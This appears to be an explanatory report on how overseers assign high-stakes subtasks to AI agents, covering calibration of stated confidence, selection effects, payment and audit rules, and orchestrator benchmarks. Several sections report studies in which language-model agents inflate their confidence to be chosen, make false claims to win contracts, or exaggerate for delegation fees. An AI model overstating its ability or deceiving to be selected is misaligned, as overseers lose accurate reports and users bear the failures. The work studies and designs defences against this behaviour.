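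Training is another option. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with a penalty for wrong answers and obtained a different level of caution for each penalty. It also used a model's refusal as the signal to pass a question on. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to all of them. A team could similarly train a more cautious agent and reserve it for irreversible work.

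### Confidence at the top of the scale

At *L* = 49, the decision depends on whether an agent's 98% or 99% is accurate, and models use that part of the scale imprecisely. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on multiple-choice and maths questions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and 85% of those answers were right. If subtasks followed the same pattern, accepting a subtask whenever Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 would lose slightly on average even at *L* = 4, since 0.79 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05.

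Small models can be more extreme. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that 87% to 97% of confidence reports were at the maximum, so only the remaining few could help separate right answers from wrong ones. Discussion among agents may push more estimates toward the maximum. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by about 10 points, to near 90%, during discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and by about 6 points in those that ended in a right one.

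Experience is a poor check on such high numbers. Fourteen successes in a row rule out a success rate below 80% at the usual 95% confidence level, but ruling out a rate below 98% takes 149 in a row, and a company deletes its original payment records only once. Small errors also matter more when the stakes are high. An agent that overestimates its chance of success by five percentage points overstates the value of the subtask by 0.25 at *L* = 4 and by 2.5 at *L* = 49.

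Jiang's results on learning yes-or-no rules from error-free examples support the same conclusion. A learner that always answers has an expected loss equal to its error rate times 1 + *L*, so it needs proportionally more examples to keep that loss down as *L* grows. Letting the learner decline to answer removes most of the need for extra examples for some rules, such as a single cut-off, but little of it for others, such as an interval with two ends.

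### Errors of level and errors of ranking

If an agent is poorly calibrated, its stated confidence is too high or too low. An overseer can fix this by recalibrating, which means replacing each stated confidence with the agent's past success rate at that confidence. Recalibration normally can't fix poor discrimination, because it leaves the subtasks in the same order. An agent with poor discrimination has that order wrong, giving some subtasks more confidence than others it is more likely to complete.

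*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) proves this for any correction that preserves the order. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, a standard correction made the confidence figures more accurate but hardly helped the classifiers choose which images to skip. Averaging five separately trained networks helped much more, because it added new information and changed the order.

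Recalibration turns all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence reports of 100 into 79%, so an overseer has to accept or reject all of those subtasks together. If it requires 80% confidence, it rejects them all, including the roughly four in five that would have succeeded, and if it requires 75%, it accepts them all, including the failures.

The choice between A and B is easier to fix, because an overseer can use each agent's record to correct its stated confidence separately. Suppose A usually states 95% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time, while B usually states 85% and succeeds 90% of the time. The corrected figures rank B higher. Subtracting the same amount from both, such as 15 points, would still rank A higher.

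*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of repair on 2,000 trivia questions answered by Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Recalibrating the model's own confidence lowered its Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but left its AUROC at 0.779. Only two of the 2,000 answers then passed a bar of 85%. Both were correct, but a system that declines almost every question is of little use. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 examples labelled right or wrong. Its AUROC was 0.852, and it let through 21% of the answers at the same bar. Of those, 11% were wrong, which is within the 15% that the bar allows.

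Both repairs depend on the new work resembling the old. On a second set of questions, 34% of the answers that the trained judge let through at the 85% bar were wrong. Moon found the same problem with recalibration. When it was fitted on one set of questions and used on another with a 75% bar, the models scored worse than if they had declined every question. An overseer who corrects A's 95% using 20 earlier migrations is assuming that the payment database migration will be like those 20.

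### The cost of holding back

Declining can also lead to a loss. If the old payment system stops working on Friday, leaving the records where they are might mean a loss of 2, so *V* = −2. The required confidence at *L* = 4 then falls from 80% to (4 − 2)/5 = 40%. Even C, at −1.0, is better than doing nothing, although B is still the best choice.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula, with a penalty of 2 for every needless refusal. Language-model judges estimated how much harm a mistake on each of 15,000 questions would do. Half of the questions had a proper answer and half called for a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 62% of the questions that called for a refusal, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92%. On an overall score from 0 to 1 that weighted mistakes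 by harm, GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.73 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.82. GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer helped it in subjects where mistakes would do little harm and hurt it in those where they would do serious harm.

Liu and colleagues' two best models show a similar tradeoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and correctly held back on 65.4% of the others. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. Suppose a completed task scores 1, a missed task scores 0, and each failure to hold back subtracts *L*. With equal numbers of both kinds of task, the two models are about level at *L* = 1, and Opus 4.7 does better when *L* is higher. At *L* = 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro would still be the better choice if fewer than about one task in five required holding back. This comparison is rough because the benchmark also counts some harmless silent stops as failures to hold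 back.

### Lowering the stakes

A team can often change *L* more easily than find a better agent. If the company keeps the original records for three months, the only loss from a failure might be the time it takes to restore them. At *L* = 0.5, the required confidence is 33%, and all three agents meet it.

A check has a similar effect if it runs before the damage is done. Suppose a rehearsal on a copy of the database catches three-quarters of failures at no other cost. The expected loss from a failure falls from 4 to 1, and A's value rises from −0.5 to +0.4, nearly as large an improvement as replacing A with B. If the rehearsal caught more than five in six failures, A with the rehearsal would be worth more than B without it. At *L* = 49, catching 68% would be enough for this. The team can also use B and rehearse, which is worth +0.8 at the original loss of 4 and the three-quarters catch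 rate.

Splitting the subtask can also work. The agent could convert 5% of the records first and stop if anything goes wrong. If every fault showed up in that first batch and the damage were proportional to the batch's size, *L* would be 0.2 and A would be worth +0.64. But a mistake with partial refunds that nobody notices for months would still get through. Splitting doesn't help if every piece is still irreversible. If a job has ten such steps that fail independently, each step needs a success rate of nearly 98% for the whole job to reach 80%.

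The order of the steps matters too. Seven of the models Liu and colleagues tested cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. They would have lost nothing by looking up the new flight first. Putting the irreversible step last also gives the agent more information when it decides whether to take that step. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' confidence was a substantially better indicator of failure at the end of a long task than halfway through, although Kaddour and colleagues found no consistent improvement of that kind in coding agents.

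An agent that can undo a mistake may still fail to recover from it. Lin and colleagues located the first error in failed and successful runs by two agents, which stated more than 84% confidence in the wrong action. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent returned to where it was before the error, but fewer than one in ten went on to succeed. A backup of the payment records is therefore more useful if someone other than the agent decides when to use it.

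Checks also cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of closely monitoring high-consequence work can make a human the cheaper choice. At *L* = 4, a rehearsal that catches three-quarters of failures saves 0.9 when A does the work but only 0.3 when B does. The team should therefore be willing to pay three times as much for the rehearsal if A is the only agent available.

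## What happens to stated confidence when it decides who is chosen

Stated confidence becomes less reliable when an overseer uses it to pick an agent. Even if every agent is honest, the highest report tends to come from an agent that happened to overestimate itself. And if agents benefit from being chosen, they have a reason to overstate their confidence.

### Picking the highest honest report

Suppose five agents would each succeed at a subtask 70% of the time. Each reports its chance honestly, but with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average report is then 70%, but the highest of the five averages about 82%, because the largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With ten agents, the highest report averages 1.54 standard deviations above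 the mean, or about 85%. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil lease tends to win it and overpay.

The error matters most when the overseer also requires a minimum level of confidence. If the minimum is 80%, none of these agents should do the work, but the more of them the overseer asks, the more likely it is that at least one will report 80% or higher anyway.

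| Agents asked | Average highest report | Chance that at least one reports over 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 16% |
| 2 | 76% | 29% |
| 5 | 82% | 58% |
| 10 | 85% | 82% |
| 20 | 89% | 97% |

Requiring a minimum stated confidence inflates the reports that pass, even with a single agent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes the equivalent case for AI systems that modify themselves and keep a change only if it tests well. The same calculation gives an average report of 85% when a single agent with a 70% chance of success clears the minimum.

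Agents that state their confidence accurately are at a disadvantage when the highest bid wins. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers ten equally good bidders, one of which bids without error. That bidder wins only if the other nine all bid too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and reports exactly that, would lose about 19% of contests against nine agents that each succeed 70% of the time.

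These agents are honest and right on average, but poorly calibrated. Recalibration would change every agent's stated confidence to 70%, so stated confidence could no longer be used to choose between them.

Real agents differ in ability, so a high report usually reflects some skill as well as luck. Suppose the true success rates of the five agents also vary around 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest report then averages 86%, and the agent that gave it succeeds about 78% of the time. Picking that agent is still much better than picking at random, but the overseer should plan for 78%.

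### Errors that copies of a model share

If the five agents are copies of one model with the same tools and information, they probably have the same chance of success, so picking the most confident copy gains nothing. The overseer would do better to average their reports. If the errors in the reports are independent, averaging all five cuts the standard deviation of the error from 10 points to about 4.5.

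But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three-quarters of the variance in their errors is shared, the winner's curse shrinks, and the highest report exceeds the average by only about 6 points instead of 12. However, the average is then hardly more accurate than a single report, because its error still has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent ones would. A constant shared bias is worse still. If every copy overestimates itself by 15 points, the average report is 85%, and the close agreement between copies makes that figure look well supported.

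Bias in stated confidence can decide which agent is chosen when it differs between models, but not when all agents share it. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of fixing each of 93 software bugs, then turned the estimates into bids. Three of the models succeeded equally often.

| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Simulated auctions won |
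|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |

Each model bid alone against a random maximum price of up to $1, so these figures aren't shares of one market. The bids included a $2 penalty for failure, so even with no running costs, a model had to state a chance of success above two-thirds to bid under $1. GPT-5.2's average was below that. The models gave their estimates before any auction, so Gemini's advantage came from ordinary overconfidence and a very low estimate of its own running costs.

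### When agents gain from selection

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Six agents each search for documents that answer a query, and a coordinator uses the results of the two that report the highest confidence. The agents finish searching before they report, so only the confidence they report can affect the choice.

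An obvious defence is to score every report with the Brier score, which rewards honesty when nothing else is at stake. If an agent believes its chance is *q* and reports *r*, its expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The report affects only the last term, so overstating by *d* costs *d*², or η*d*² if the designer gives the score a weight of η. Selection brings its whole benefit *b* at once. An agent just below the cutoff therefore gains by inflating its report whenever

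*b* > η*d*².

With *b* = 0.05 and η = 1, an agent gains by inflating its confidence by any *d* below about 0.22. For example, an agent whose true confidence is 70% but who must report 85% to be selected would lose 0.0225 on its score and gain 0.05 from selection. Quadrupling the weight η only lowers this limit to about 0.11. Whatever the weight, some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain from a small lie.

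Zhou and colleagues tested this on 200 queries, using two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They fixed each agent's search results and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final report under three sets of payoffs. The last column covers agents whose initial confidence ranked outside the top two.

| Payoff described to the agent | Mean rise in report (95% interval) | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
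|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | 0.218 (0.196–0.249) | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection plus a Brier score | 0.070 (0.053–0.088) | 51.6% |

The baseline is essential because simply asking again moved reports by an average of 0.185 in one direction or the other.

The Brier score worked better than the theory predicts. The payoffs set both *b* and η to 1, so crossing the cutoff was profitable from any distance, yet almost half of the agents stayed below it. They may have been reluctant to exaggerate or may not have worked out that exaggerating was profitable. A second test supports the latter explanation. When the models could call a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff under the same Brier score. More capable models, which can do this calculation themselves, might therefore inflate their stated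 confidence more.

To see how inflated confidence affects the team, Zhou and colleagues also simulated agents that always gave the report that earned them the most reward. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, the coordinator chose the same agents as it would have from honest beliefs on about 2% of queries. Neither selected agent had found anything relevant on 65% of queries, compared with 46% when the reports were almost perfectly honest.

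Better calibration doesn't remove the incentive to inflate confidence. In another simulation, the agents discussed their confidence before reporting it. This improved the calibration of their beliefs, lowering their Brier score from 0.414 to 0.198, but made the beliefs less useful for choosing between agents. On a measure of document ranking where 1 is perfect, the result fell from 0.453 to 0.364. The agents could still gain under the Brier score by inflating their confidence, and when they did, the result fell further to 0.301.

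### Making honesty pay

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule called the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. It changes an agent's payoff in four ways.

1. The coordinator subtracts the benefit of selection from every agent it selects, so selection is worth nothing in itself.
2. A selected agent pays for displacing others. With one place to fill, it pays the runner-up's reported chance of success.
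3. A selected agent earns credit if its work turns out to be good.
4. Every agent, selected or not, receives a Brier score for its report.

The credit and the score require someone to check the work. The coordinator audits each agent at random, with a probability that doesn't depend on the agent's report. The coordinator then divides the credit and the score by that probability, so occasional audits give the same expected payoff as auditing every time.

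Suppose A and B compete for one place, where success earns 1 point. A estimates its chance of success at 70%, and B reports 85%. If A reports 95%, it takes the place, loses 0.85 points for displacing B and gains 0.70 on average, for a net loss of 0.15. Its Brier score also falls by 0.25² = 0.0625 on average. A therefore loses about 0.21 points in total by exaggerating, so it should report 70% and let B have the work.

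A simpler rule, which Zhou and colleagues credit to Boutilier (2011), only cancels the benefit and applies the Brier score. Under that rule, A loses 0.0625 for the same exaggeration. If A reports just over 85%, it loses about 0.02, compared with 0.17 under the full rule. Honest reporting is best for A under both rules, but the full rule penalizes small lies much more when they change who gets the work.

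The researchers tested both rules with the same six-agent team, again giving the models the tool that listed payoffs.

| Rule | Mean distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Same choice as honest beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Benefit cancelled, plus Brier score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Cancelling the benefit accounted for nearly all of the effect. The simpler rule reproduced the honest choice more often than the full mechanism, by 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). The full mechanism did better in a simulation where agents slightly misjudged their payoffs. With random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.05, it led to the wrong choice in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.6% under the simpler rule.

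### What the payment rule requires

The models in these experiments inflated their reports for a benefit that existed only as text in a prompt, and stopped when other text removed it. A company that runs its own agents can avoid the problem more easily by never telling them that selection has any benefit. The payment rule is more useful when the benefit is real and the overseer can't remove it, as when agents belong to different companies.

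A model may also fail to respond to a rule that makes honesty the best policy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran auctions in which the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so no bidder could gain by misstating its value. The larger of two Llama models bid its exact value in all 30 auctions, while the smaller one did so in only one of 30. The smaller model's bids were mostly close to its value, and the right bidder won every time, but that would not be enough for an overseer who also needs an accurate probability.

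The coordinator must also know exactly how much selection is worth to each agent. When its figure was off by 5%, the simpler rule reproduced the honest choice about 15% of the time and the full mechanism 46.5%, down from 100% for both. The example of A and B shows why the error affects the full mechanism less. If 0.05 of the benefit remains after the deduction, A can profit by exaggerating when it is within 0.22 of B's report under the simpler rule, but only when it is within about 0.05 under the full mechanism. In a market where winning one contract brings publicity and further customers, nobody could estimate the benefit that precisely.

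Checking the outcomes is the hardest requirement to meet for a high-stakes subtask. A coordinator can check documents that an unselected agent has already found, but not whether C would have converted the payment records correctly, since only one agent converts them. The team could ask every agent to rehearse on a copy of the records and then score its report against the rehearsal, but by then the rehearsal results would be a better guide to choosing an agent than the reports.

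Infrequent audits also make the payments erratic. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, more than half of the rounds had no audit, and the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing. Zhou and colleagues assume that agents try only to maximize their average payoff in the current round and don't collude, but copies of one model might collude easily.

### Reputation as a restraint

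An overseer who can't pay agents to be honest might hope that they will be honest to protect their reputations. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that collects a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user sees the result only if she delegates, and then updates her opinion of the agent's honesty and ability.

They prove that fully honest reporting can't be an equilibrium over two rounds. If the user expected complete honesty, she would attribute any failure to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by lying. Reputation restrains an agent only if a failure could lose it the next fee and it cares enough about that fee. An agent that the user trusts strongly can exaggerate freely. This is a problem for high-stakes work, where overseers tend to choose the agents they trust most.

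The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it the true chance of success for each task, so that any exaggeration would be deliberate. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that an agent should always exaggerate, the model exaggerated 72% of the time. It underestimated how readily the user would accept a confident report, and it factored in damage to its reputation even when a failure couldn't cause any.

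In a further test, the model answered multiple-choice maths questions and had to judge its own chances.

| | Asked directly | Paid for delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Mean confidence on correct answers minus mean confidence on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when it reported 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

If subtasks followed this pattern and a failure lost four times as much as a success gained, accepting every report of 90% confidence or more would go from gaining 0.34 per subtask to losing 0.30.

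Recalibration would correct the extra overconfidence but would not restore the lost difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers. In the version where the model knew its chances, Arghal and colleagues estimate that a trusting user lost 68% of the value of delegation because the model exaggerated. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could have recovered only 29% of that loss.

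### Whether agents have a stake in selection

An agent on a team within one company usually gets no fee for a subtask and may not remember its last one. Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence even when nothing depended on selection, so a high bid isn't evidence of a motive. But training and competition can both give agents a reason to seek selection, or habits that have the same effect.

If a training scheme awards 1 point for completing a subtask and 0 for failing or declining, volunteering is worthwhile at any chance of success above zero. Training agents directly on whether they are selected can also affect their honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches with false product claims rose slightly, from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen3-8B under one training method and from 2.28% to 2.60%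 for Llama-3.1-8B under another. When the models were trained to write popular social media posts instead, false information became more common with Qwen and less common with Llama. The study is reasonable evidence that such training can encourage overclaiming, but it doesn't show that today's agents habitually overclaim.

Instructions can produce far more overclaiming than that. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) set up 50 business scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's work. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities and one goal, to win the contract. Nothing in the default instructions permitted deception, but six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions with a single round of bids. In a version that did permit it, Qwen3-Max-Preview revised its strategy after seeing the result of a session, and its win rate rose from 12% to 56%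 while it made more false claims. An orchestrator's prompt that tells agents to compete for subtasks could have a similar effect, even if its author only wanted them to show initiative.

Companies have something to gain when a model selects their product over a competitor's. OpenAI forbids developers of plugins, which add outside services to its models, from writing descriptions that manipulate which plugin a model selects. Its guidance gives "pick_me" and "best" as examples of wording to avoid. The rules show that OpenAI considers this manipulation worth preventing, but not how often developers try it.

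NEAR AI runs a market where agents bid on tasks such as code reviews and research reports and are paid in cryptocurrency. According to NEAR AI's instructions, the buyer picks a bid and puts the money in escrow, and the agent collects it when the buyer accepts the work. Payment on acceptance discourages bids for obviously impossible work, but it is a weaker safeguard when a fault surfaces months later, as the error in the partial refunds might.

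Market rules can favour successful bidders even if no agent wants to win. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes an experimental market in which 25 agents submit prices and written proposals for each other's tasks. The chosen contractor receives at least half of its bid, however bad the work. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. If overclaiming brought in more money than it cost, this rule would spread it through the population even if no agent planned to deceive.

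An agent with its own aims would have another reason to overstate its ability when a subtask offered access or influence that served those aims.

Overseers can test for inflated confidence by sometimes asking an agent for an estimate and telling it that the answer won't affect the assignment. The difference between those estimates and ordinary bids on similar subtasks would measure the effect of selection, much as the no-payoff condition did for Zhou and colleagues. An auction such as *Agora* (2026), which corrects bids for past overconfidence, would need the same comparison, because a correction learned from estimates that didn't affect assignments may be too small once agents compete.

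## How an overseer assigns work and what it can get wrong

An overseer that doesn't trust the agents' bids can use its own information to choose an agent. It has to split the job, describe each part, find out what each agent can do, choose one for each part, brief it, monitor its work, and reassign the subtask if the work goes badly. If the overseer makes a mistake at any step, it may give the payment records to the wrong agent or brief the right one incorrectly.

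### Splitting the job

It is sometimes better not to split a job. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 166 tasks in areas such as course management, online shops and stock data. The main agent could do the work itself or hand parts of it to helpers. The researchers judged that 89 of the tasks called for helpers and 77 did not. The table covers five of the eight models.

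| Model | Delegated needlessly | Failed to delegate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 101% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 67% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | 89% |

If a model delegated at random, its two error rates would add up to about 100%, however often it delegated. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol showed no ability to tell which tasks needed help. With helpers, it succeeded about a quarter less often than when it did the same tasks alone, while Kimi K3 succeeded about 30% more often. In over half of the cases where a single agent succeeded but an agent with helpers failed, the main agent had passed on a helper's failure.

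Even a very good division of the work may not make it more reliable. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their own ideal plan for each task, it succeeded about as often as it did alone. With the plan, it needed about 13% fewer steps but cost more than three times as much. The researchers designed those plans to run work in parallel and keep bulky material out of the main agent's context, so a plan designed to catch errors might do better.

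The overseer then needs to describe each part. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stating the agent's role, its resource limits, how often it must report and what proof of ability it must provide. For the payment records, the overseer should also state that the agent must keep the originals until someone has checked the copies. If the description is only "Convert the records to the new format", the agent decides whether to keep them.

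### What the overseer knows about each agent

A role label such as "database specialist" may be only a line in an agent's prompt. Ding and colleagues tested what labels do by replacing general helpers with specialists, each with its own instructions and tools. The change made the overseer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, delegate much more often but did not improve its judgment of when to delegate. It failed to delegate on 17% of the tasks that called for helpers, down from 53%, but delegated needlessly on 57% of the others, up from 9%. Its success compared with working alone barely changed.

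Past results are more useful. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks. The orchestrator couldn't do the work itself, so it created helpers, chose one of six smaller models to run each, told them what to do and combined their results. At first it had only descriptions of the six models based on public information. The researchers then added notes from earlier runs, covering workflows, practical tips and "model cards" that recorded how each helper model had performed.

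With these notes, GPT-5.4's score for diagnosing software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4 out of 100. The score was only 12.6 without the model cards, 14.0 without the tips, and 14.6 without the workflows. The notes came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar work.

An overseer can't count on learning each agent's abilities by watching it work. In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang et al., 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned the work of up to three agents in a simulated kitchen, using models of different strength. Without any information about the models, Claude struggled to work out which agent should do what. When it was given each model's success rate, the team completed more orders per dollar, especially if the team included weak models.

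### Ability varies with the kind of work

A single success rate can still mislead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its agents performed on different parts of AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person several hours. Their success rate was 79% for checking training runs but only 25% for writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

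Suppose an overseer knows only the 46% success rate. If a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, the agents need at least a 75% chance of success to be worth assigning, and the overseer wrongly keeps them away from checking training runs. If a failure does half as much harm as a success does good, they need only 33%, and the overseer wrongly lets them write inference code.

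*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses instead. A finer profile needs more data, though. If an overseer divides B's 20 migrations into four kinds, each kind has about five attempts, and even five successes in five give a 95% interval for the success rate with a lower bound of about 57%.

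Filling the gaps with experience from a different kind of work can hurt performance. Gao and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 notes from various tasks before a web search task. Notes from earlier web searches raised its score from 19.1 to 23.6, while notes from reading long documents lowered it to 11.4.

Track records have other weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk work. An overseer can cause the opposite error by always giving B the hardest migrations, which makes B look worse than it is. A software update, such as a new model version, can also make a record suddenly out of date. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advises retesting any agent after such an update.

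### Choosing an agent

When an overseer has several subtasks to assign, the best agent for one may be more valuable on another. Suppose agents A and B can each take one subtask, and the overseer knows their chances of success.

| Agent | Convert the payment records | Rewrite the refund report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 85% |

Agent B is better than agent A at both converting the records and writing the report. If B converts the records and A writes the report, they average 1.20 successes (0.90 + 0.30). If they swap tasks, they average 1.55 (0.70 + 0.85), so an overseer who counts only successes would assign the conversion to A. But suppose a success scores 1, a failed conversion scores −4, and a failed report scores 0. The expected total is then 0.8 (0.5 + 0.3) if B does the conversion and 0.35 (−0.5 + 0.85) if A does, so an overseer who accounts for the stakes should assign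 it to B.

Matching agents to tasks is an example of the assignment problem. Putting agent *i* on task *j* has a score *A*ᵢⱼ, where lower is better. The overseer wants the assignment with the lowest total score that gives each agent one task and each task one agent. With ten agents and ten tasks, there are 3,628,800 possible assignments. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, in time that grows with the cube of the number of agents.

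Amayuelas and colleagues gave six language models tables of random costs and compared their answers with the algorithm's. Larger models found the best pairing more often but cost more to run. The researchers also checked for invalid answers, such as giving one agent two tasks, leaving a task without an agent or inventing a lower cost. An overseer that already has the costs has no reason to risk such errors, since an ordinary program can do the calculation. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues more generally that fixed steps such as looping and branching don't belong in a system that samples its answers from a probability distribution.

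Real overseers rarely have a table of costs, and SwarmBench is closer to their situation. GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, averaging 50.5 across eight kinds of task, and Qwen3-30b-a3b was the worst at 25.2. Three of the eight mainly tested choosing and directing helpers.

| Task | Best of ten orchestrators | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing research papers from several angles | 81.4 | 50.7 |
| Diagnosing software failures | 10.0 | 0 |
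| Treasure hunt | 10.3 | 0 |

In the treasure hunt, the orchestrator stayed at a base and sent out fast scouts and slower carriers to explore a hidden map and bring back chests. It earned points only for chests that reached the base.

Poor assignment may not fully explain the very low scores, because the helpers ran on small models, none of which scored above 3.2 at diagnosing failures alone. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.2 alone and 2.0 as an orchestrator, so delegation didn't help it on this task. GPT-5.4 and the other orchestrators are also older than the leading models of late 2026, which may assign work better.

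### Briefing the agent

A helper often has only the information the overseer passes on. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator assigns work on proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. For each task, the orchestrator chooses the helper's role, instructions, background notes, files and model. The helper can't see the orchestrator's conversation. If a similar system were converting records, and a person had told the orchestrator that partial refunds need special treatment, the agent doing the conversion wouldn't have that instruction unless the orchestrator repeated it.

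Gao and colleagues used a language model to score how well orchestrators split, delegated and combined work. Its scoring guide lists common faults in delegation:

- a vague role, such as "help me think"
- a model chosen without regard to its card or the kind of subtask
- a subtask too broad for one helper
- several helpers with overlapping duties
- a helper that never receives a clear task.

The judge's scores for delegation correlated with a person's at about 0.7 to 0.8. On average, the orchestrators were worse at combining results than at splitting or delegating the work, so an overseer can brief every helper well and still draw the wrong conclusion from their reports.

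Permissions can limit the damage from a bad brief. The Lean system gives parallel helpers separate files to edit, but nothing enforces the separation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the permissions the next subtask requires. If the agent converting the payment records can write to the new database but can't delete anything from the old one, an omission in its brief can't lead it to delete the originals.

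### Whether the assigned agent objects

An agent can catch a bad assignment that its overseer missed, but only if it speaks up. Tomašev and colleagues borrow two ideas from the study of human organisations to explain why it might not.

An authority gradient is a large difference in experience, ability or rank that gets in the way of communication. The term comes from aviation, where a junior pilot may hesitate to correct a captain. A senior person may also overestimate what a junior one knows and give incomplete instructions. Similarly, a capable orchestrator may give a weaker agent work that is too hard for it, and the agent may accept because training has made it inclined to agree and follow instructions.

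A zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that for current AI models, this zone includes almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. This becomes more dangerous as work passes down a chain. If a person tells an orchestrator to "clean up the old payment data", the orchestrator might tell an agent to delete it, and that agent might tell another to run the command. Each instruction looks acceptable by itself, and no agent checks whether the person meant to keep a backup.

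On average, models in the AgentAbstain benchmark held back from only 59% of the tasks that called for it. Liu and colleagues defined holding back generously, counting agents that asked a question, warned about a conflict, or did the safe part of the task and blocked the rest. So in the other 41% of tasks, apart from some where agents stopped without explanation, agents didn't raise the problem at all.

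Most of the models Barkan and colleagues tested also accepted too much work that was beyond their abilities. Neither experiment compared an order from a superior with the same request from an equal, so although they show that agents object too rarely, they don't show that authority is the reason.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an instruction, or ask a person to confirm it, when it is technically allowed but ambiguous in context. An overseer can make this easier by asking for objections before work starts and by not recording refusals as failures. Too many questions would be a problem, though, because each one takes up the overseer's time.

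### How closely to direct the work

After the briefing, an overseer can dictate every action or leave the details to the agents. Amayuelas and colleagues compared these approaches in their simulated kitchen, where agents fetch ingredients, cook and deliver dishes before the orders expire. In one arrangement, an orchestrator chose all the agents' actions. In another, a planner wrote a general plan, updated it when an order arrived, finished or expired, and let the agents choose their own actions. In a third, the agents worked without an overseer. The table gives results for six agents.

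| Arrangement | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as orchestrator | 98 | $27.10 | 3.6 |
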